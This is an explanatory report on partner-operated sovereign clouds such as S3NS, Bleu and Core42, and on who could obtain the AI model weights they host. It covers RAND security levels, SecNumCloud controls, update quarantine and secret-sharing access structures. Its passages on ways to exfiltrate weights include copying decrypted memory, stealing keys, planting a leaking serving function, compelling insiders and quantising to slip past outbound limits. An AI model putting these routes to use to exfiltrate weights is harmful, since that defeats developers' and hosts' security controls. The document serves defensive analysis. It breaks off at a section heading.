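# Partner-operated sovereign clouds and who can reach the AI model weights they host

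## What is a partner-operated sovereign cloud, and what does it mean to reach weights held in one?

A partner-operated sovereign cloud is a cloud service that a local company runs in its own country, with its own staff, on technology licensed from a foreign vendor. The vendor, usually American, designs the platform and continues to update it. The local company, or operating partner, runs the data centres from day to day and is subject to the law of the host state, the country where the data centres are located. S3NS, for example, runs one in France on Google's technology.

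Demand for such clouds comes mostly from governments and regulated industries that worry about American law. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises organisations choosing a cloud to consider that some providers fall under foreign laws that can force them to hand data to their home authorities. France designed its SecNumCloud certification scheme partly to address that worry. According to ITIF (2025), a US think tank that regards the scheme as protectionist, a provider must keep customer and technical data in the EU, use EU-based support staff and keep non-EU shareholdings below 25 per cent. An American company cannot meet the ownership rule itself, but it can license its technology to a company that does.

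Vendors and partners designed these clouds to protect customers' records. Some governments now also want them to serve closed AI models, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let people use but not download. Serving such a model puts its weights on the partner's machines, although they belong to neither the partner nor its customers.

### Why a stolen copy is permanent

The asset is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which fill terabytes for a leading model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Someone who copies the weights pays only the running cost. The model developer, the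 company that trained the model and owns the weights, also can't suspend the thief's access or see what the thief asks the model.

The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy, because the file runs without any contact with its owner and its holder can duplicate it at will. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A thief still needs hardware to run the model. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of how states depend on foreign AI, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for its openly published Kimi K3. That shuts out hobbyists but would not stop a state or a large company.

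Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but they must be decrypted when the model runs. To answer a question, an accelerator performs an enormous number of multiplications between the weights and numbers derived from the user's text, and no known method does this on encrypted numbers at a useful speed for large models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict design in which the weights arrive encrypted and only the accelerator decrypts them. Even in this design, the weights are unencrypted in the chip's cores and memory during computation.

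A model that serves users is also a steadier target than one in training, whose weights keep changing. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in accelerator memory, points out that the same weights stay there for long periods while the model answers millions of requests, so an observer who catches fragments can piece them together over time. Confidential computing, a set of processor features that encrypt data in memory or isolate it from the machine's operator, is the main technical attempt to address this risk.

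### Three ways to run a cluster abroad

Who works near those unencrypted weights depends on who operates the site. A US firm may run a cluster abroad with its own technology, as Amazon does in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. A host-country firm may run one itself, or a local partner may run a US vendor's technology. The same kinds of people are involved in each case, but their roles are divided differently.

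| Role | US firm operates | Host-country firm operates | Local partner operates US technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer (owns the weights) | The vendor itself, or its customer | Customer of the local firm | The vendor itself, or a third company |
| Cloud vendor (builds, licenses and updates the technology) | Also the operator | The local firm, or several suppliers | US company that does not run the site |
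| Operating partner | None | None | Local company |
| Building owner | The vendor or a landlord | The local firm or an affiliate | The partner, an affiliate or a landlord |
| Host state | Binds the site and staff on its soil | Binds the operator as a whole | Binds the partner as a whole |
| Vendor's home state | Binds the operator directly | Has no direct hold on the operator | Binds the vendor, and so whatever the vendor can still do |

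Real projects can span more than one column. For Stargate UAE, a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'* reports that the data-centre company Khazna is building the infrastructure. The Emirati AI company G42 owns most of Khazna, and Cisco, Oracle and SoftBank are working with G42 on the first phase. More than one company can correctly be said to "run" such a place, but for the security of weights, the useful answer is whoever administers the machines.

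Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), part of a project that Google.org funds, argues that the severity of the risks depends partly on whether a US hyperscaler (one of the very large cloud companies) or a foreign company operates the site. A partner-operated cloud involves both. Google Cloud says that in its version, the local partner has exclusive control of identity management, authentication and the cryptographic roots of trust (the master keys on which all the others depend), while Google's standard operators have no direct access. The partner therefore holds much of the control plane, the software that creates, configures and manages a cloud's machines, accounts and permissions, though Google still writes the code. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and it covers the protection of customers generally, with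 no special provision for a developer's weights.

### Four forms of reach

Here, reaching the weights means being able to obtain a usable copy, directly or through someone else. Being near the hardware is not enough. A guard who can open the server room but cannot read an accelerator's memory does not have reach, though an administrator on another continent might.

The simplest way to reach the weights is to copy them, decrypted, from a machine that is using them. Their size offers some protection because terabytes leaving a network should be noticeable, but RAND warns that a thief could keep only four bits of each number and still have a model that performs decently. If a model is split into specialised parts, even a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises setting limits on outgoing data as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they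 are.

Obtaining a decryption key is harder to detect than copying the weights because the key is tiny, though an attacker also needs the encrypted file. The keys that matter include those a cloud uses to recognise its own administrators. One of RAND's examples is an attack on Microsoft's Outlook service, in which intruders used a single cryptographic key to forge login tokens and enter the accounts of dozens of organisations. Weight custody is control over where the weights are stored, who holds their keys and who may use them, and this control can be divided among different companies.

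Someone who can alter the software that handles the weights may need neither a key nor a login to the machine. The serving program decrypts the weights or receives them decrypted, and a small change can make it leak them. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns one weight at a time, which anyone can run repeatedly until they have the whole model. Both the people who write the updates and the people who install them have this kind of access. One safeguard is attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of which software is running. Whoever holds the decryption key can check this evidence before releasing the key, but the check is only as good as their knowledge of what the approved software does.

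Finally, a state or a criminal can compel a person who is able to do any of these things. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Compulsion can also be lawful, or so discreet that customers never learn of it. According to RAND, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG and read the classified traffic of dozens of countries for decades. But an order to hand over weights yields nothing if nobody under the state's authority can copy them, obtain the keys or change the code. The division of technical duties therefore determines much of what a legal order can achieve.

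### Reach is different from the power to switch off

Being able to reach weights is different from being able to interrupt the service that hosts them, though arguments about sovereign clouds often confuse the two. In *Sovereign 2.0*, Stark and Wilkie (2026) treat legal compulsion and the loss of a supplier as separate threats, along with physical attack and weakening cryptography. The distinction matters more for weights than for most data. When Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East in March 2026, customers lost service, but such damage does not give an attacker a copy of the data. A vendor that stops sending updates leaves the partner with an ageing cloud but learns nothing about its contents. Conversely, a technician who copies the weights would prefer that the service kept running, since an outage brings investigators.

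Software updates can nonetheless give a vendor both powers. If updates install without review, the vendor can break the cloud by withholding them and could, in principle, read its contents by altering them. If the partner inspects each update first, the vendor loses much of its power to read the contents but keeps most of its power to interrupt the service.

A host state may also want to reach the weights because it fears being cut off. *Sovereign by necessity* distinguishes depending on a foreign-operated service, which the supplier can revoke, from possessing a model that the state can run under its own control. A closed model in a partner-operated cloud is, by contract, revocable. Copying its weights would immediately put the model in the state's possession.

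### RAND's security levels

Most discussion of how well a site protects weights uses terms from the 2024 RAND report. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 specialists and listed 38 ways to attack weights. They sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should probably stop attackers in that class.

| Level | Attackers it should defeat | Some measures that bear on a hosted model |
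|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Best-effort encryption, access control |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | All keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | No third-party service has access to weights; at most 20 people can copy them |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; no third party may enter the protected setup |
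| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, or sealed hardware that cannot output weights |

RAND's security levels address insider threats only from SL3, so a cloud that meets SL2 carries no assurance about the partner's own staff, however good its defences against outsiders. SL3 bans third-party access, but RAND accepts weights on a cloud provider's machines at that level if the network is dedicated to sensitive data and no other organisation shares the devices. It also lists "on-premises deployment", where a separate organisation runs the model independently, as one of its environments. Whether a partner-operated cloud can meet SL3 therefore depends on whether the partner has access to the weights or only houses them. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4, though a more bespoke one might.

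As RAND acknowledged, the levels are rough aids to judgement. Specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's analysis of attacks also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND cautions that weights will be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. That is a large qualification when the host state is one of the parties that might try to reach the weights.

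Thiergart and colleagues have since drafted controls for AI laboratories that want to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that sites that only run finished models can be built to SL5 now with proven technology, though they would need fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. In 2024, RAND had said that SL5 was not yet attainable. RAND has also extended the five levels to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind training.

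### Two views of the local operator

Supporters of the partner-operated model see it as a sensible trade. The host country gets a service run under its own law by its own administrators. The vendor supplies the engineering, so the weights sit on a platform whose design the AI developer may already know and trust. The vendor and the partner can also check each other to some extent. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes how S3NS intercepts every Google update and holds it in a separate quarantine environment. A developer that refuses such terms may in practice have to choose between a host-country firm with its own platform and having no presence in that market.

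Critics object that the partner adds a third set of staff, contracts and governments to those of the developer and the vendor. *CloakLM* argues that even in ordinary clouds, the developer cannot audit or control the people who run the infrastructure. RAND's specialists were beginning to agree that insiders are a serious risk, and some wanted the number of people with authorised access to weights cut to the low tens. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer that he expected weights to be "significantly harder" to secure if laboratories build abroad, although he was speaking of foreign sites in general. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* gives some reason not to base the case on geography. It describes a visit to a G42 data centre whose controls, by G42's and Microsoft's account, matched typical American commercial standards, and it questions whether such controls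 would hold against state attackers in either the UAE or the United States.

Part of the disagreement arises because these clouds now hold model weights as well as customers' own files. Stark and Wilkie call a cloud sovereign when identity, privileged access and cryptographic keys stay under local authority, so that no single foreign provider or jurisdiction can dictate what happens. This protects a ministry's files, but to an American developer it means that a company under foreign law has much of what it would need to copy a model. By Google's own description, the vendor gives up the most security-critical controls, which also weakens the claim that the vendor "keeps technical control."

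Which view fits a given cloud depends on how the powers combine. If the partner's administrators can decrypt the weights on their own, they have independent access, and the host state needs to compel only them. Under two-party control, the partner and a second company, perhaps the vendor or the developer, must both act before either can reach the weights. A thief would then have to corrupt both organisations, and a government would need power over both.

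## How do existing partner-operated clouds divide the work between vendor and partner?

Details such as who approves a login and who holds a key determine whether the vendor and the partner must both act before anyone can reach the weights. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence group Thales, is the best-documented case. Bleu, also French, is owned by the IT services company Capgemini and the telecoms operator Orange, and offers Microsoft's Azure cloud and Microsoft 365 office software. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, was set up to bring the same Microsoft products to German public bodies. Core42, part of G42, has two clouds in the UAE, one on Azure and a private one on mostly open-source software.

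Two older cases involve Microsoft's cloud. From 2016 to 2021, T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, acted as "data trustee" for the German edition. In China, 21Vianet operates Azure under licence.

In the table, a question mark means the point is unconfirmed. The entries for Delos, T-Systems and 21Vianet give only the broad division of roles and are not based on an audit.

| Duty | S3NS | Bleu | Delos | Core42 on Azure | Core42 private cloud | T-Systems trusteeship (closed) | 21Vianet |
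|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the building | ? (S3NS runs the data centres) | ? (French sites) | ? | ? | G42 | ? (German sites) | ? |
| Has administrator rights | S3NS | Bleu | Delos | ? | Core42's local staff | Microsoft, with T-Systems controlling access to customer data | 21Vianet |
| Runs identity and root certificates | S3NS | ? | ? | ? | Core42 for identity; certificates ? | ? | ? |
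| Holds encryption keys | S3NS, at least for stored data | ? | ? | ? | "Managed locally"; holder ? | ? | ? |
| Writes updates (signer ? throughout) | Google | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft; Core42 for its control layer | Core42 and Red Hat | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Inspects updates | S3NS | Bleu, if it is to qualify | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Lets vendor engineers in | S3NS says Google staff have no access | ? | ? | ? | No remote access, according to Core42 | T-Systems, case by case | ? |
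| Outside check | SecNumCloud, December 2025 | ISO 27001 and health-data certificates; SecNumCloud pending | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

### Who controls S3NS

Google supplies the software and S3NS does almost everything else. Thales puts the S3NS staff at nearly 200 people in France. They operate the infrastructure and data centres and decide who may access the data. S3NS watches for intrusions from its own security operations centre, and Thales runs a second one. S3NS also has access to Google's source code, according to Thales.

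Google's formal influence over S3NS appears small. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that Google has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote or veto (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). According to Patience's analyst report *S3NS & Sovereignty* (2026), Google is thought to hold about 20 per cent of the shares. Both can be true, since a minority shareholder can agree to do without votes.

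It is less clear who owns the buildings and servers. Geraud de Lescazes spoke of Thales as having its own data centres, while Patience describes the machines as dedicated Google infrastructure that S3NS alone operates, and neither account settles the question. Ownership matters less for access to the weights than who can log in to the servers.

S3NS sells two products with similar names. PREMI3NS is the separate cloud that S3NS operates, while CRYPT3NS adds encryption and data-location controls to Google's ordinary cloud regions, where Google still runs the machines. A developer told that its model will run "on S3NS" would need to ask which product is meant.

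### What SecNumCloud requires of operations and staff

Much of what outsiders can know about S3NS comes from the rules it had to satisfy. ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) sets the requirements for the French certification. The provider must give each user under its responsibility a personal account, and anyone who needs a shared technical account must first log in to their personal one. Administrators must work from terminals that they use for nothing else. The provider's own administration interfaces must be unreachable from public networks and require strong multi-factor authentication.

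The provider must also list the access rights that no single person may combine. It reviews everyone's rights once a year and checks every quarter who can use the shared accounts. But the provider chooses which rights are incompatible, so a qualified cloud could separate account creation from log deletion, for example, and still let one administrator copy a model. The rule allows for two-person control but does not guarantee it for any particular asset.

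Vendor engineers can still access a customer's data when solving that customer's problem requires it, but the provider must first obtain the customer's explicit consent and confirm that the engineer has passed the required vetting. An engineer working remotely from outside the EU must also connect through a secure gateway, where a vetted supervisor watches the session live and can question or forbid any action.

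The rule for remote maintenance of the infrastructure itself is looser in that an engineer who has not passed the vetting may still connect through the same kind of supervised gateway. The provider must log the engineer's actions as administrator activity and withdraw the access afterwards. Patience reports that Google personnel have no access to PREMI3NS, which would make S3NS's practice stricter than the rules require. But the qualification alone would not prevent S3NS from admitting a supervised Google engineer in an emergency.

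ANSSI wrote the consent rule to protect the *commanditaire*, the organisation that buys the cloud service. When a ministry uses a closed model through the cloud, the ministry is the buyer and the model developer is a supplier. On that reading, the developer would have no right to be asked before a support engineer worked on a machine holding its weights, unless it was also a customer or had negotiated that right separately.

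The encryption rules require the provider to encrypt stored data so that nobody can recover it from a reused disk or a stolen drive. ANSSI's examples include at least one key per customer. The provider must keep the keys in a secure software or hardware container or on a separate medium. These measures protect the data from thieves and other customers, but they don't prevent the provider from using the keys, because the provider runs the encryption.

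An authority in an EU member state must issue the certificates that prove the identity of machines and services. The ceremonies that generate the master keys must take place in the EU with the provider present. Both requirements are consistent with Google Cloud's statement that its local partners control the cryptographic roots of trust.

Entering the rooms that house the production system requires two personal factors, such as a badge and a code, and the provider reviews the entry logs at least monthly. A vetted employee must supervise any visitor who does maintenance there. Nobody may move customer data or equipment off site without written authorisation from the provider's management. The provider keeps event logs for at least six months and must acknowledge alarms daily.

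The provider must be able to inspect service-related data leaving its infrastructure, such as billing records and incident logs, and remove anything that would expose customer data. The rule restricts the content of this traffic but not its volume, which RAND recommends limiting to guard against the theft of weights. Usage reports that a model developer might want in order to spot misuse would probably have to pass through the partner's filter first.

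### One update, from Google's release to installation

An update from Google goes first to S3NS's quarantine environment, which contains no customer data. SecNumCloud requires the provider to check there that the update is authentic and harmless, using dedicated equipment that the provider itself operates in a zone isolated from the rest of the infrastructure. The inspection system must keep logs and be open to a code audit. S3NS examines each binary (a compiled program) with automated reverse-engineering tools and checks it against security criteria. Its staff then run the new version and compare its behaviour with that of the previous one. S3NS decides whether to install the update in the production environment, which customers use, only after these tests. The provider must also keep a history of software versions so that it can rebuild the system as it was on a given date.

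Thales reports an average of five million updated components a year, or roughly 14,000 a day. That is far more than people could read, so the checks are automated. Checks of this kind should catch crude tampering, or a program that suddenly opens a new network connection. A small, deliberate flaw that resembles an ordinary bug would be much harder to find.

Access to the source code helps only if S3NS can show that the binaries it installs were built from the code it read. Otherwise, an auditor could read clean source code while the machines ran something else. S3NS could check this by compiling the code itself and comparing the result with the binaries it receives. Thales mentions source access and binary inspection separately, and it is unclear whether S3NS makes this comparison.

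Entirely new services go through a longer process. Patience describes a "turnup" phase in which Google delivers the service to S3NS's infrastructure, followed by staff training, a security assessment and ANSSI's qualification. S3NS expects a quicker procedure agreed with ANSSI to cut the time from delivery to availability from about six months to about one.

### What ANSSI has checked, and what companies only claim

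ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) states that the S3NS service meets the SecNumCloud rules. The decision is dated 17 December 2025 and is valid for three years, provided that S3NS keeps its commitments under the scheme. It covers infrastructure, platform and container services, on which customers run their own software. The only condition of use in the annex is a recommendation that customers follow ANSSI's advice to users.

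ANSSI's decision does not cover ready-made software services. When ANSSI issued it, it also did not cover managed AI services, which Thales described as a later addition. This matters for closed models. A customer could already rent graphics processors and run an openly available model on them, but a vendor that wants to offer its own model as a managed service needs ANSSI to qualify that service as well.

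Before such a decision, an independent evaluator appointed by ANSSI checks hundreds of technical and organisational requirements on the candidate's premises, according to Clubic's *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal*. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud, premier bilan 10 ans après la sortie du référentiel* lists 263 requirements and 1,200 control points, while Patience counts 276 requirements. Evaluators then re-examine a third of the scope each year.

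So an outsider can reasonably believe that S3NS separates its administration network, vets the staff it must vet and has a working system for inspecting updates. The evidence is weaker that Google staff never enter the environment and that S3NS reads Google's source code in depth, because these are the companies' own accounts. Sworn testimony, such as Google's on its observer seat, is more reliable than those accounts because the witness risks punishment for lying, but it is weaker evidence than there is for the first three claims, since nobody has inspected a machine or a shareholders' agreement as a result.

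The evaluators tested whether S3NS protects its customers' data from outsiders and from foreign law. They did not check whether S3NS's own administrators could copy an American developer's model weights, and had no reason to.

### Bleu's unfinished application

According to Orange Business, Capgemini and Orange each own half of Bleu, which they created in January 2024 with its own operating resources. Microsoft says it holds no shares in Bleu. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, testified at the same parliamentary hearing that Microsoft is only a technology supplier without operational control, and that Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. As described, Bleu's division of duties resembles that of S3NS, with one company writing the software and another running it.

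ANSSI has not yet approved Bleu's SecNumCloud application. Applications pass through milestones numbered J0, when the company files, to J3, when ANSSI decides. ChannelNews' *Bleu obtient les certifications ISO 27001 et HDS* reports that Bleu passed J0 in April 2025 and J1 in November 2025, which allowed technical and operational audits to begin. The expected approval date has slipped from the first half of 2026, given in ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering*, to the end of 2026, given in FrenchWeb's *Microsoft 365 dans le cloud Bleu*, which was produced with a company that moves customers to Bleu. LeMagIT reports that a decision usually takes two to three years from filing, which would put Bleu's between spring 2027 and spring 2028.

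On 1 December 2026, Clubic and Alliancy's *Free Pro décroche SecNumCloud et veut démocratiser l'hébergement souverain* each listed SecNumCloud-qualified providers, and both included S3NS but not Bleu. Neither list is presented as complete, but Bleu's qualification would have been important enough that both would probably have mentioned it.

*Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Bleu had entered general availability with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year. Bleu holds two certificates, which the audit firm LSTI issued in August 2026. One is for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and covers Bleu's hosting, maintenance and support work. The other allows it to host French health records. The certificates show that an outside auditor has examined how Bleu manages security, but they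 don't establish how it handles Microsoft's updates or who holds its keys.

Bleu does not yet have SecNumCloud qualification, which a government order has required for hosting the French state's sensitive data since 22 August 2026, according to Clubic. Bleu therefore has a strong reason to build whatever update inspection and support gateway ANSSI demands, and Microsoft has a reason to cooperate. Until the audits end, the only evidence for comparing Bleu with S3NS is Bleu's plans and descriptions from its owners and supplier.

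### Delos and the two Core42 clouds

Delos, an SAP subsidiary, follows the same general pattern in Germany as the operator, with Microsoft as supplier. How they divide keys, certificates and support access is unconfirmed, and France's rules don't bind Delos. Germany may also get a partner-run Google cloud. Google has confirmed to Patience that a dedicated German region is in development, but S3NS and Google have not said who would operate it or which certification it would seek. Readers can therefore infer little about the division of duties from the American supplier's name, because each national contract settles it separately.

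Core42's two clouds differ from each other more than Bleu differs from S3NS. The public one is Azure with Insight, a control layer that Core42 wrote. Microsoft (2025) promotes "strict access controls and encryption" as benefits of sovereign clouds in general, but does not identify who administers this one or holds its keys. A control layer on top of Azure normally leaves the underlying machines to whoever runs Azure, so Microsoft may well still administer them. If so, this cloud is closer to CRYPT3NS than to PREMI3NS, and Core42 enforces customers' policies while Microsoft operates the cloud. Abu Dhabi's government plans to process more than 11 million digital interactions a day on a cloud from Microsoft and Core42.

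Core42 describes its private cloud much more fully, in a brochure aimed at buyers with secret and top-secret data. The servers are in data centres that G42 owns, and cleared staff in the UAE operate them, with no offshore support or remote administration. Core42 manages encryption keys locally and offers a version with no outside connection. If the brochure is accurate, no foreign vendor has standing access. However, no outside audit supports these statements, and the building owner, the operator and the platform's main developer all belong to the same group.

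The platform runs Red Hat OpenStack, an American company's product, on hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Dell, so the brochure's claim that no foreign-controlled software lies in the critical path is too strong. Because the OpenStack code is open, Core42 can inspect it and keep using it if Red Hat withdraws. But Red Hat still prepares the releases that Core42 installs, and the brochure describes no quarantine or inspection step like the one at S3NS. The private cloud is better understood as a host-country firm running its own platform than as a partner-operated cloud, and a model developer would be relying on G42 alone.

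### The two older models

21Vianet operates Azure in China because Chinese licensing rules keep foreign companies from running a public cloud there by themselves. Microsoft licenses the technology to 21Vianet, which runs a physically separate copy of Azure and signs the contracts with customers. 21Vianet is an operator in the same sense as S3NS. The purpose was market access, so no equivalent of ANSSI asked whether 21Vianet could detect a hostile update from Microsoft.

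In the German trusteeship, Microsoft supplied and ran the cloud, while T-Systems controlled access to customer data. A Microsoft engineer who needed to reach that data had to ask T-Systems, which approved access for a particular task and a limited time, and supervised the work. At S3NS, by contrast, the local company operates the cloud and has to guard against its supplier's code. On paper the German arrangement came nearer to two-party control, at least for logins, because Microsoft's administrators needed T-Systems' consent and T-Systems did not run the platform itself. It did less to control updates, which came from Microsoft, the company whose access T-Systems was supposed to limit.

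Microsoft closed the service in October 2021 for commercial reasons, and no known breach prompted it. It had stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and announced ordinary Azure regions in Germany instead. It said that customers' needs had changed and that the isolation made it harder to provide the flexibility and consistency they wanted. The separate cloud had cost more than the standard one and received new features late or not at all.

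S3NS now faces the same pressure. Every quarantine and inspection takes time, and customers compare the result with Google's ordinary cloud. If S3NS cuts the delay for new services to about a month, it will remove much of the disadvantage that the German cloud had, but its staff and ANSSI will also have less time to find problems in what Google sends.

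## When does a partner add another way in, and when does it add a check?

A partner adds another way in if it can access the weights independently, and adds a check if access requires both the partner and the vendor (two-party control). The same firms and staff could work under either arrangement, so a list of the companies involved is little help in telling which one is in place.

A partner can add both a check and another way in to the same cloud. S3NS inspects Google's updates, but neither company has described a step at which S3NS's administrators need Google's consent to use the accounts and keys they hold. The checks they have described therefore apply only to Google.

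Security engineers have long preferred mechanisms that need two people to unlock them. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes a classic statement of the idea, which credits R. Needham with applying it to computers in 1973. If a mechanism needs two keys, different organisations can hold them, and no "single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* uses the term separation of duty for an organisation trusting two different people only when they act together.

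### Access structures

In cryptography, an access structure is the list of groups whose members can together obtain a secret. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a simple kind, in which the owner divides a secret into n pieces so that any k of them can rebuild it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

For k = 2, the method is to draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the height of the secret and give each person one point on it. Any two of these points determine the line, and so the secret, but one point alone leaves every secret equally likely, because a line can be drawn from it to any height on the axis. For larger k, Shamir used a curve instead of a line. He also worked with remainders after division by a prime number, which makes the secrets exactly equally likely to someone with too few points.

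Shamir was concerned with how to store keys. A single copy can be lost in an accident, but every extra copy increases the danger of a break-in or a betrayal. In his example, a company signs its cheques digitally. If each executive has the whole signing key, any one of them can misuse it, but if the key is split so that signing takes three pieces, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. He thought the method ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who must cooperate, which fits an American vendor and a foreign partner. He also warned that giving each member a veto can paralyse the group. In a cloud, a partner that refuses to cooperate could stop the model from starting, but the developer would lose service there without losing its weights.

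Shamir's scheme counts pieces, and some arrangements depend on who holds them. According to *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing*, Ito, Saito and Nishizeki were the first to study general access structures. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, simplified their method to two operations:

- **A or B:** give both people the whole secret.
- **A and B:** give A a random number, and give B the number that must be added to it to make the secret, ignoring multiples of some fixed number.

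If the fixed number is 100 and the secret is 42, A might receive 87 and B 55. These add up to 142, and subtracting 100 leaves 42. A's 87 is compatible with every secret from 0 to 99.

These operations can be nested, as in "(A and B) or (C and D)". Benaloh and Leichter proved that no system of counting pieces can produce that rule, even if some people hold more pieces than others. Suppose it takes t pieces to rebuild the secret. A and B together hold at least t, so one of them, say A, holds at least half of t. Likewise, either C or D, say C, holds at least half. A and C can then rebuild the secret, although the rule doesn't allow that pair. A cloud might let the vendor and partner start a model together, and let the developer and an outside auditor do so in an emergency. If the cloud only counted keys, some unapproved pair, such as the vendor and the auditor, could also start the model.

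*A Monotone Circuit Construction for Individually-Secure Multi-Secret Sharing* (2024) uses the example "(P1 and P2) or (P1 and P3)", where P1 must always take part. If P1 is the model developer, either the vendor or the partner can help it start the model, but they cannot obtain the key without the developer, even together.

All these structures are monotone, which means that a group that can obtain the secret can still obtain it when another person joins. A vendor that can reach the weights alone can therefore still reach them after a partner joins. The partner becomes a check only if the vendor gives up something, such as a key, a login or the right to install code without review.

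An overlooked way in can also cancel a check. T-Systems' trusteeship in Germany controlled Microsoft's logins more tightly than its updates. If an update could have copied the data unnoticed, the access structure would have been "(Microsoft and T-Systems) or Microsoft", meaning Microsoft alone could have reached the data. There is no known case of an update doing this, but the login rule would not have prevented it.

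Secret sharing protects a key only while it is in pieces. Shamir's cheque-signing device rebuilds the key, signs and then destroys its copy. But a model in constant use needs its weights decrypted the whole time, and anyone who can read them from the machine doesn't need a share of the key. An access structure for a cloud has to include those people too.

### A worked example with invented numbers

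Suppose that 200 vendor employees and 150 partner employees have access, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of agreeing to help a thief. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and do not estimate the risk at any real cloud. Assume for now that each employee's decision is independent of the others' and that a thief needs only one person inside a company.

The chance that no vendor employee turns is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times. The chance that at least one does, V, and the equivalent for the partner, P, are:

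V = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18.1%

P = 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ = 13.9%

Under independent access, the thief succeeds if any of the 350 people turns. Under two-party control, someone must turn at each company:

Independent access = 1 − 0.999³⁵⁰ = 29.5%

Two-party control = V × P = 2.5%

With the vendor alone, the risk is 18.1 per cent. Adding the same 150 partner employees raises it by more than half or cuts it to about a seventh of that, depending on what they can do without the vendor.

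Whether the host state can direct the partner depends on its law and on how far it will go. If it can, P = 1, so independent access is certain to fail, and the risk under two-party control is V, or 18.1 per cent, the same as with no partner.

That fallback assumes that the partner cannot get around the technical protection by itself. The partner's staff work beside the machines, and hardware protection can fail. Give corrupted partner staff a 20 per cent chance, q, of defeating it without the vendor:

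P × [V + (1 − V) × q] = 13.9% × (18.1% + 81.9% × 20%) = 4.8%

The risk nearly doubles but is still far below the vendor's own. It is much higher if the host state also directs the partner, because P is then 1 and the formula gives 18.1% + 81.9% × 20% = 34.5%.

| Situation (invented inputs) | Vendor alone | Independent access | Two-party control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff turn at random | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.5% |
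| Host state directs the partner | 18.1% | 100% | 18.1% |
| Corrupted partner staff have a 20% chance of defeating the hardware | 18.1% | 29.5% | 4.8% |
| Host state directs the partner, whose staff have that 20% chance | 18.1% | 100% | 34.5% |

The vendor may have a shortcut of its own, such as a hostile update that passes the partner's inspection. If that also works 20 per cent of the time, the risk when staff turn at random rises from 4.8 to 7.9 per cent. If both shortcuts are equally likely to work, two-party control is no better than the vendor alone once each succeeds about 58 per cent of the time.

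### A second person or a second company

A vendor can require two of its own employees to act together without involving a partner. With the same inputs, the chance that at least two of the 200 turn in a year is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹ = 1.7%

That is lower than the 2.5 per cent for two companies, because 200 people form 19,900 pairs, while 200 vendor employees and 150 partner employees form 30,000. If employees turn against their employer one at a time, a second company protects no better than a well-enforced internal rule. RAND recommends such rules at SL3, requiring at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, with no way to bypass them, and several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy of the full weights.

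Reducing the number of people with access works about as well. RAND's SL3 measures allow up to 100 people to work with the weights through a channel that limits output, up to 50 to use them directly on an isolated network and up to 20 to make copies. In the example, if only 20 vendor employees had access, the vendor's risk would be 2.0 per cent with no partner and no two-person rule.

A second company is more useful when a thief gains control of a whole organisation. RAND describes attackers who use investments or grants to gain leverage over a company, and companies whose leaders knowingly allow access. A vendor compromised in either way can order any two of its employees to cooperate, which defeats its internal two-person rule. If the partner must also act, the risk is the partner's 13.9 per cent. Combining the two measures, so that two vendor employees and one partner employee must all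 act, gives a risk of 1.7% × 13.9%, or about 0.2 per cent.

### When one thief works on both companies

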